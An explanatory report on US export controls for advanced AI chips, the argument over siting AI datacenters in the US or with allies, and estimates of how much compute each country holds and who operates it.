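# Export controls on AI chips and the siting of AI datacenters in the US–China competition

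## AI chips, datacenters and export licences

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and a number of other countries. The same rules influence where companies build AI datacenters, which need these chips to operate. The restrictions in their present form date from October 2022. Two administrations have since widened them, suspended parts of them, loosened them for some buyers and tightened them for others. They now reach far beyond China. For example, a Singaporean company that wants to put American-designed chips in a Malaysian datacenter may need permission from the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the government wants to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress in both, partly because Chinese policy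 channels commercial technology into military use.

### Chips and the buildings that hold them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that engineers first built to draw images for video games. Drawing an image means doing the same small calculation for many points at once. Running a neural network is similar, because almost all of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers. A GPU applies one instruction to many pieces of data simultaneously, while an ordinary processor does such work a few steps at a time.

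*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, adapted its GPUs to AI. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores, the first of which could each multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third in one clock cycle. It also built in support for shorter numbers. A 16-bit number is less precise than a 32-bit or 64-bit one, but it takes up at most half the memory and the chip can process it faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their attached memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Fast processors therefore spend more of their time waiting for data, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies it has become subject to export controls itself.

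Nvidia's rivals make chips with similar specifications. The best 2025 chip from AMD, another American designer, was 12% faster at 16-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's best. Del Sozzo and colleagues still think the gap is too small to shift the market, and they attribute much of Nvidia's hold on it to CUDA, the Nvidia software for which most AI developers already write their programs.

An AI datacenter is a building, or a campus of buildings, where thousands of these chips work together over very fast connections. The building mainly supplies electricity and removes heat. Nvidia's B300 chip, released in 2025, draws two to three times as much power as a top server processor of the same year. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that these physical needs are the binding limit on where AI can run, because software skill cannot make up for a weak grid, little water or poor network links. The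 choice of a site is hard to undo because the substation and cooling plant cannot be moved along with the chips.

### Training, inference and model weights

Developers use compute (computing power) for training and inference. To train a model, the developer starts with a network of more or less random numbers, then repeatedly feeds it text or other data, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts the numbers slightly. Training the largest models occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service produces answers around the clock for hundreds of millions of people.

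Training a model produces its weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has defined weights as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). The weights fit in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training, though running it still takes chips. A datacenter that only runs inference, which means answering users' questions, also needs the weights, so moving even this seemingly harmless work abroad puts a copy of them there.

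Compute matters to the competition between the United States and China partly because AI models' demand for it is growing faster than chips are improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months. Chips improve at roughly half that pace or less, so a developer who wants to stay at the front has to keep buying more chips as well as better ones. Chips are also the easiest input to stop at a border, because advanced chips are physical goods from a handful of companies, while research ideas travel in papers and in people's heads. China's own supply is small. The same researchers report that Huawei, its leading AI chip maker, had production capacity equal to about 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025.

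In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its November rule on chips that foreign companies rent over a network, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warns that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term now required by an executive order.) How much computing power limits a capable developer is debatable. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly built its well-known models with a few thousand H800s, chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed for the Chinese market, and compensated with better engineering. This is evidence that good engineering can make up for some of a shortage of chips, though DeepSeek might still have benefited from having more.

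### Why American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, mostly in Taiwan. A finished chip can go from there to a server factory and then to a datacenter in a third country without entering the United States. An ordinary export law, which covers goods that leave the country, would not apply to that chip.

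The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. As Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set out, a product made abroad falls under US export regulations if it passes two tests. The first concerns how it came into being, and there are two ways to meet it:

- The product is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, such as controlled know-how for designing chips.
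- A factory produced it with the help of equipment that is itself the direct product of such technology or software. The equipment has to be essential to production, but testing machines count.

Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so the second route covers even chips that no American designed. BIS used this route to apply the rule to Huawei in 2020, and any manufacturer that used American technology to make chips for Huawei came under US controls.

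The second test is the product's destination. For AI chips, this test once covered a list of countries, plus companies anywhere that were headquartered in China or another embargoed country. It now applies worldwide, and the November 2026 rule kept that scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

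Passing both tests puts the chip under US jurisdiction but does not ban anything. The next step is to find out whether the transaction needs a licence.

### How a licence works

A licence is permission from the US government for a specific transaction in controlled goods. The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Transfers within a country matter for datacenters because a server can change hands or uses without crossing a border.

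Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS identifies items by codes in its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025) explains that the code 4A090 covers computers and components containing these chips, so sellers can't avoid the rule by shipping the chips inside a server. BIS also keeps an Entity List of recipients, both companies and people, that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy.

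Destinations fall into Country Groups, each labelled with a letter and a number, and a country can be in several at once. Group A:5 gets the most favorable treatment. Its members can use the widest range of licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for whole categories of trade, according to the National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026). The D groups mark concerns such as national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missile technology (D:4). Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted 22 such countries when BIS extended its chip rules to the whole group in 2023. Macau is not on the list, so the rules often name it separately, as in "D:5 or Macau".

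The chip rules depend both on a company's location and on where it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A German company in Munich may need no licence for a chip that a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city cannot buy without one.

BIS and other agencies review each application under a policy that BIS has announced in advance. Two such policies recur in the chip rules. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant overcomes that presumption, though BIS clarified in 2023 that they may still consider such applications individually and approve them. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the facts of each sale with no presumption either way. When BIS moved some sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected about 100 more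 applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

Approval can also depend on promises about what happens after delivery. Applicants under that rule must certify, for example, that the buyer screens its own customers to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely. Such conditions give a government some influence over how datacenters abroad are run, in addition to its power to block sales.

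### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

The rules need a number that separates a controlled chip from an ordinary one. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Manufacturers usually advertise speeds that already include this doubling, so TPP can be calculated by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the field's standard chip for comparison, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

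Multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so both give a result of about 15,800. If the results differ, the rule uses the highest. It excludes the faster speed that manufacturers also quote for data in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

A chip meets the strictest definition, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 therefore qualifies if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less.

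The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined high TPP with connections to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then designed the H800, which matched the H100's speed for AI arithmetic but had a slower connection, and sold it legally in China. In response, BIS replaced the connection test with the density test in 2023.

### Four parties, up to four countries

A datacenter can be tied to several companies and countries at once. One company designs the chips, a second may own them, a third may operate the datacenter, and the host state might be home to none of the three. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, similarly distinguishes between the amount of compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the datacenters' owners and the nationality of the chip vendors.

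*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 datacenter projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 18% of the projects, which account for 48% of the investment. For AI projects, the American share of investment was 56%. The true figure may be higher, because the review could not identify the operator for another quarter of the AI investment.

US export rules apply differently to each party involved in a datacenter. The chip designer's technology helps bring the chip under US law. The location of the datacenter can trigger a licence requirement, and so can the headquarters of its owner or operator, wherever they do business. Since November 2026, the rules have also covered Chinese customers who use enough computing power by remote access, meaning over a network and without possessing the chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block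 China from indirect access to American AI*, describes Megaspeed International, a company to which nearly all of this applies. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and sells computing power to Chinese companies, using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian datacenters, some of them in Malaysia. It is also suspected of diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer or country that was not allowed to have them.

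### Main steps since 2022

- October 2022: BIS introduces licence requirements for advanced AI chips bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS revises the thresholds and extends the requirements to all of Country Group D:5 and to companies with headquarters there.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
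- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it, as recounted in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026).
- January 2026: BIS adopts case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of D:5 and Macau companies need licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).
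- July 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moves the United Arab Emirates from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access by D:5 and Macau companies, adds licence requirements for five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

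## The case for keeping AI datacenters at home or with allies

The siting argument is the claim that AI datacenters should be in the United States or allied countries so that other governments cannot seize or control them. Its best-known advocate, Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the case in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He was starting an investment firm that would bet on his forecasts, so he stood to gain if others came to share them.

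### The forecast behind the argument

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher, a level he called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argued that developers could then run hundreds of millions of copies to improve AI itself, which might fit a decade of progress into a year. The resulting superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage.

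In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), released the same day, Aschenbrenner compared such an advantage to the West's in the first Gulf War. Western forces were 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and, by his figures, killed about a hundred enemy soldiers for each one they lost. He thought only a two-year lead in superintelligence could open a gap of that size, because the AI would do the weapons research.

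Aschenbrenner applied this forecast to datacenters in the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. The largest training clusters of 2024 drew about 100 megawatts, and if the trend continued, their successors would draw 10 gigawatts by 2028. Companies were already looking for sites, including in the Persian Gulf, where governments offered power and money. Aschenbrenner objected to the Gulf sites, asking Patel, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" He believed these companies were planning for ordinary products and had not noticed that the same datacenters might one day train and run superintelligence.

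### Theft, seizure and leverage

Aschenbrenner's most immediate worry was that a host state (the country where a datacenter stands) would steal the model weights. Someone with access to the building has more ways to reach them than a hacker abroad. He mentioned side-channel attacks, which recover secret data from physical traces of a computation, such as electromagnetic signals. The host might keep the copy or pass it to China. In his worst case, the stolen model could do AI research, which would let China automate its own research and erase the American lead even if it had been far behind. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at the policy institute RAND, supported the narrower point about security, telling the AI news site Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder" to protect if companies built abroad.

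It is less clear how much a site at home would help, because moving a datacenter from Abu Dhabi to Texas would still leave several other routes for theft. Aschenbrenner himself thought American labs were so careless that China could already get their secrets in San Francisco. He also thought their research methods mattered more at that stage than their model weights, and those methods are in employees' heads as well as on servers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese components used in datacenters in the United States could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage.

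A host country could also send in troops or police and take the datacenter. Aschenbrenner expected hosts to be more tempted to do this as the competition intensified. If Gulf states hosted a quarter of the compute and seized it, the United States would keep an advantage of only three to one. Patel asked why the ratio mattered, since a country might only need enough compute to start automating research. Aschenbrenner replied that even the smaller share could run tens of millions of AI scientists, perhaps enough to develop new biological weapons. Unlike a theft of model weights, a seizure would be obvious at once, and the owner would also lose the chips.

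If the United States depends on a datacenter abroad, the host government can ask for something in return for not stealing from it or shutting it down. Aschenbrenner called this "implicit leverage" and complained that it would give dictators "seats at the AGI table". He compared it to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. Leverage is harder to document than theft or closure, because a threat that works may never become public.

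When Patel brought up the difference between training and inference, Aschenbrenner said it was hard to draw, which complicates any compromise that keeps training at home and allows inference abroad. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, much of the computing consists of the model producing answers, which looks like inference from outside. Owners could also connect several inference sites later and train a model across them.

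Aschenbrenner saw some merit in the objection that Gulf states would turn to China if the United States refused to work with them. In response, he proposed that a small coalition of democracies develop AGI and that a larger coalition, including dictatorships, share in the benefits. Even under this strict version of the siting argument, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, could run American AI products or models of the previous generation.

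### Uranium deposits and stored bombs

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should give datacenters priority over chip factories, even though it already depends on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips. He compared foreign chip factories to foreign uranium deposits, and a foreign datacenter for AGI to letting another country make and keep "the literal nukes". He thought the United States should rely more on Japan and South Korea for the factories.

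The comparison is about how close each facility is to the final product. A government that takes over a uranium mine still has to enrich the uranium and build a weapon, and one that takes over a chip factory still has to build a datacenter and train a model. A datacenter running an advanced model already contains the finished product.

The model weights in a datacenter are harder to guard than a bomb, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals on the server, so the owner may never find out. But a model needs chips and electricity every time someone uses it and soon becomes outdated, whereas a bomb keeps its power without help from its maker. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, point out that a model running in a local datacenter will fall behind unless its provider keeps updating it.

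The uranium half of the comparison understates the importance of chip factories. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, though Patel recalled that Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, planned to buy the rights to every deposit in the world because he did not know how many there were. Advanced chip factories are few, and most of the important ones are in Taiwan. Aschenbrenner recognized the danger of this concentration in the interview, when he asked Patel to imagine all the world's uranium being in Berlin during the Cold War.

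Since the 1950s, the United States has stored nuclear weapons in allied countries such as West Germany and Turkey, on the condition that American forces kept custody of them. This precedent suggests that who runs and guards a datacenter matters as well as where it is.

In a discussion of inference with Patel, Aschenbrenner compared a datacenter to a uranium refinement plant. Such a plant can supply power stations or a weapons program, and outsiders have to inspect it to know which. Similarly, the same chips in a datacenter can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model.

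### Five premises and how to test them

The siting argument needs five premises, and evidence could weaken each of them.

1. Compute decides who leads in AI. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, expects access to compute to "play a decisive role" if current trends continue. Aschenbrenner was more ambivalent than his argument requires. He told Patel that compute was "overrated" and estimated that secret research methods could be worth as much as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. The test is how far developers with few chips fall behind those with many. If they keep matching the leaders within months, the premise is weak.

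2. Nobody can move a datacenter in a crisis. An owner could ship the chips out but would need another site ready to take them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, and a German one 42. A replacement could therefore take as long as the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner considers decisive. Software is much easier to move. An owner with spare chips elsewhere can transfer the work and delete the weights, if there is enough warning. To test this premise, one would look at how much spare capacity owners have and how quickly they have recovered from the loss of a site.

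3. The host can use what it takes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts part of this premise. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, writes that a host could run advanced AI at large scale on such a site but would not thereby gain the ability to push the technology forward. A good test would be whether local engineers could keep a cluster working after the operator's staff had left and the suppliers had cut off support.

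4. The United States has room for the datacenters. Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could power them and called the obstacles "entirely self-made". Phillips-Robins and colleagues think no single country can build everything, partly because of local opposition and partly because some foreign laws require companies to process data inside the country. The evidence to watch is how many large American projects get power on time.

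5. Allies are safer hosts than other countries. Aschenbrenner separated democracies from dictatorships, presumably because courts and voters can restrain a government that wants to seize property. Soliman (2025), in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, rejects that test as too narrow. Soliman argues that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown a clear preference for American technology by working with American companies and investing in American AI infrastructure. Past behavior could help settle the disagreement: how often each government has taken foreign property, demanded private data or passed technology to China.

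The argument still holds if one of its premises fails. Stolen model weights are useful to a thief whether or not the datacenter can be moved. A host that can switch the site off has leverage even if it has no engineers who can run it. If the United States cannot build enough datacenters at home, the risks of building abroad remain the same, but avoiding them means having less compute or relying more on allies.

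### From a general rule to conditions

Janet Egan, who wrote the CNAS report, is among the analysts who agree that compute is decisive but want the United States to promote American compute abroad and secure it there. Egan argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use, and that an American lead can crowd out rivals. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* quotes a similar account of American policy from RAND, which presents US support for Microsoft's expansion into the UAE as part of an effort to build an American-led technology system. One purpose was to keep Chinese companies from becoming entrenched there.

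War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues that datacenters in the Gulf give the United States leverage over their hosts, because each deal ties the host to American technology. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes mutual dependence, with American companies relying on Gulf energy and money, and Gulf states relying on American technology for their plans to move beyond oil. In a dispute, the side that could hold out longer would have the advantage. A host that needs new chips every few years has a reason to cooperate, but a company in the middle of an important training run may be unable to wait even a few weeks.

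Amodei's essay treats expropriation as a real but secondary danger. He ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, placing the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, and non-democratic countries with large datacenters third. He writes that governments in this third group "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside for their own ends. He worries less about them than about China because most have no company that develops leading models. In a footnote he adds that datacenters in these countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them, and that they pose little risk unless they are very large. He advises caution about very large datacenters in countries with weaker legal protections. This rule is narrower than Aschenbrenner's and would permit many smaller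 projects in the Gulf.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on building with allies. They want a loose coalition of democracies to share the construction, since the United States will run into limits at home and should not rely too heavily on the Gulf, partly because of the region's wars and ties to China. They also tell prospective hosts that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain power similar to that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They present this as a benefit, but it is the same leverage that worries Aschenbrenner, and allies would have it too. Spreading datacenters among several allies reduces what any one of them could demand, but the United States would still depend on them.

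Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published in August, breaks the problem into four risks:

- Theft and sabotage: spies or insiders could take weights and other secrets, damage equipment or tamper with a model.
- Jurisdiction: the host's own laws may let it compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Even close allies have laws and intelligence services that do not always serve American interests.
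- Dependency: once much of the American AI industry relies on foreign sites, host states can use that reliance in a diplomatic dispute, and moving away would be expensive.
- Physical vulnerability: another country may attack the site, as Iran did in March 2026 when its drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East.

Aschenbrenner warned about hosts ruled by capricious dictators who might break their promises. The Brookings version is broader because it also covers hosts that apply their ordinary laws or fail to stop a third party's drone attacks. No agreement with the host can guarantee protection from those attacks.

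Brookings also compares the danger with that of the world's dependence on Taiwanese chip factories, but calls the analogy imperfect because datacenters are unlikely to become as concentrated. It leaves open the use of foreign sites and asks which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. The answer would depend on factors such as who operates the site and how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States. The August paper sets out the problem, and a framework for comparing the risks is due over the following nine months. The project receives some of its funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds datacenters around the world.

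This is a more practical question than whether to build abroad at all, but it involves the same difficulty that Aschenbrenner raised with Patel. If a license allows a datacenter in the Gulf to answer customers' questions but not to train new models, that restriction is worth little unless somebody can check what the chips are doing.

### The dispute over a decisive race

Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 makes the siting argument urgent, but critics have disputed the forecast. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that it depended on several leaps of faith. Kannegieter wrote that language models could not reason and invented facts too often to do reliable research, citing, among other evidence, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. The puzzle result is out of date, because newer models have passed the human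 average.

Kannegieter's warning about haste has held up better. Leaders who believe that a few years will settle an existential contest can justify almost anything to win it. Kannegieter's examples are the anti-communist "red scares" in the United States and the domino theory, which held that if one country fell to communism its neighbors would follow, and which helped lead to the Vietnam War. The article does not discuss where datacenters should go, but its warning applies to both sides of that debate. A government in a hurry might turn away a host it could have worked with safely, or accept a risky one because the site would be ready sooner.

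If AGI arrives soon, even a lead of a few months could matter. Patel pointed out that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, so a rival may be only months behind and being first may not decide much. Aschenbrenner answered that months would matter once AI did the research, since a year might separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superior one. Amodei is similarly concerned that the leader might be able to keep extending its lead, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

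This mechanism is plausible, but it does not show that rivals would stay behind. They can learn from published research, train their models on the answers of better ones, or use models with publicly released weights. Aschenbrenner's case that the race would be decisive would be stronger if the leading developers pulled further ahead as AI took over more of their research, and weaker if followers kept pace.

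Much of the siting argument holds without such a race. Aschenbrenner also feared that stolen weights would help terrorists and rogue states make new weapons, which would be dangerous no matter who led in AI. Host countries could also have leverage without a race, just as oil exporters could hurt the American economy in the 1970s without being able to dominate the world. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would probably be enough to do real harm, if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline.

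The race premise matters most for how strict the rule should be. If the first country to build superintelligence gains lasting dominance, even a small chance of losing a very large datacenter may be unacceptable, however cheap the power is. If several countries can stay competitive, a government can weigh the serious risks of theft and leverage against the benefits of building abroad, as it would for a port or pipeline.

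## Measuring how much computing power is where, and who controls it

What a host state could take or withhold depends on how much of the world's compute is on its territory. No public register lists the world's AI chips, and much of the debate relies on estimates from one research group, Epoch AI, which derives them from company accounts, customs records and press reports. When publications agree on a number, it is often because they all took it from Epoch.

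### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. Companies rarely publish exact numbers, so the researchers combine reported revenue with typical prices, analysts' estimates and media coverage. They leave out smaller designers but think the five companies account for the large majority of AI compute.

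A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so Epoch converts its chip counts to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

By this measure, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the total at 17.1 million and says it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports about 12 million H100-equivalents in some 60 very large datacenters, which Epoch considered roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute in July 2026.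 That implies a total of about 44 million. Projecting the January figure to July at Stanford's growth rate gives only about 27 million, so the true number could be anywhere in that range.

The total also goes out of date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in a single quarter of 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) puts their combined capacity at that of 2 million H100 chips.

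Most of Epoch's estimates have an upper bound about twice the lower one. The researchers are most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its recent chips, and least confident about Amazon. They count chips when they are delivered, which may be well before a datacenter switches them on, and they don't subtract retired ones. Retirements have made little difference so far, because the last two years of shipments account for most of the stock.

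The H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip does arithmetic, but inference often depends more on how fast memory can supply the data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its limits in October 2023. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, so the unit understates how much inference China can run on them.

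Measuring computing power by arithmetic speed may understate American capacity too. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running AI agents with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute. Newer chips have improved more at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests, and most new compute goes to the United States.

### Shares by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch used trade records for its latest country estimates, from October 2026. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and customs data indicate where they go next. Epoch then adds the chips China makes for itself.

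The American share is rising. The US accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same report, but a much smaller share of performance because many of its chips are weaker models. Measured by electrical power, China's share is about 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

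The Gulf states, America's allies and everyone else therefore share the remaining 18% or so. The Gulf states are far from hosting a quarter of the world's compute, as they do in Aschenbrenner's example. Allies don't have much either. In May 2025, Epoch AI described the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

Gulf states have large plans, however. Europe 2031 lists announced projects totaling almost 24 gigawatts in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe, including 8.5 gigawatts in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, 5 of them at a campus planned in Abu Dhabi. Even so, the forecast puts the share of the world's compute in all countries outside those three regions at only around 11% by the end of the decade. Some announced projects will fail, and the United States is also building quickly.

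An older Epoch dataset put China's share at 15% in May 2025, but it listed only known clusters, so comparing it with the newer, lower figure can't show that China's share fell. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated its Chinese figures as a lower bound because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

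Customs data have other gaps. Many chips stop at a server factory in another country before they reach a datacenter, so analysts could count them in the wrong country. Smugglers also falsify paperwork, and by Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's compute. A chip in a Malaysian datacenter counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it.

These errors are probably too small to change which country has more compute. Epoch's shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. If China's true share were double Epoch's estimate and the difference came entirely out of the American share, the United States would still have about three times as much as China.

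### Who owns and operates the datacenters

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A similar share is located in the United States, but the ownership figure includes chips the five companies own abroad and excludes chips other companies own in the United States. It also doesn't show who uses the chips, because most developers of leading models rent theirs, as Epoch AI points out.

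The best evidence on who runs datacenters outside the United States is *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 projects by Aris Richardson of RAND and seven co-authors. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as datacenters, supercomputers or national clouds. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand and took nothing directly from the AI's summaries. The review covers 123 countries and $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

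Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the datacenter or provided cloud services from it. Supplying only hardware or money was not enough.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
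| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. Most of the Chinese companies' 5% is inside China, and their projects elsewhere account for only 1% of the investment. The paper's figure of about 53% for the share operated by foreign companies seems to include Chinese companies' projects in China. Without those, the share is about 49%.

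American technology is even more widespread than American operators. US companies were involved, for instance as suppliers or owners, in projects that made up 93% of AI investment. Every AI project for which the researchers could identify the GPUs used American designs.

The 48% is a rough estimate for several reasons. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi campus was announced, and they include projects that may never open. About 12% of all projects had already reported serious setbacks, and in Malaysia 30% had. The researchers also used investment as a stand-in for compute, although a dollar buys more in some countries than in others. Because they asked about "sovereign" projects, they may have missed ordinary commercial datacenters.

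The biggest gap is the 36% of investment with no known operator. If American companies turned out to run all of it, their share would rise from 48% to 84%. They account for about 75% of the value of projects with a known operator.

### Two grounds for jurisdiction

International law recognizes several grounds on which a government can claim authority over a datacenter. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Malaysia therefore has a claim over a datacenter on its territory, and the United States has one too if an American company operates it. The home country of the people whose data are on the servers might also make a claim.

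The United States and China already have laws that make their companies hand over data on request, wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments could also use operators to keep records, check whether AI developers keep their promises about compute, and enforce rules. They consider this potentially the most far-reaching American tool for influencing AI abroad after export controls. It would also apply to chips already in place, which an export ban cannot recover.

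To estimate how far American jurisdiction might extend, they added the two principles together. They took 54% as the share of world computing capacity on American soil, a figure from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, and then added the American-operated part of the rest:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

Using the 56% for AI projects instead gives 80%. Epoch's newer data suggest a slightly higher figure of about 82%, if 72% of AI compute is in the United States and American companies operate 56% of the 18% that is in neither the United States nor China. This figure is only a rough guide because it combines estimates made in different ways.

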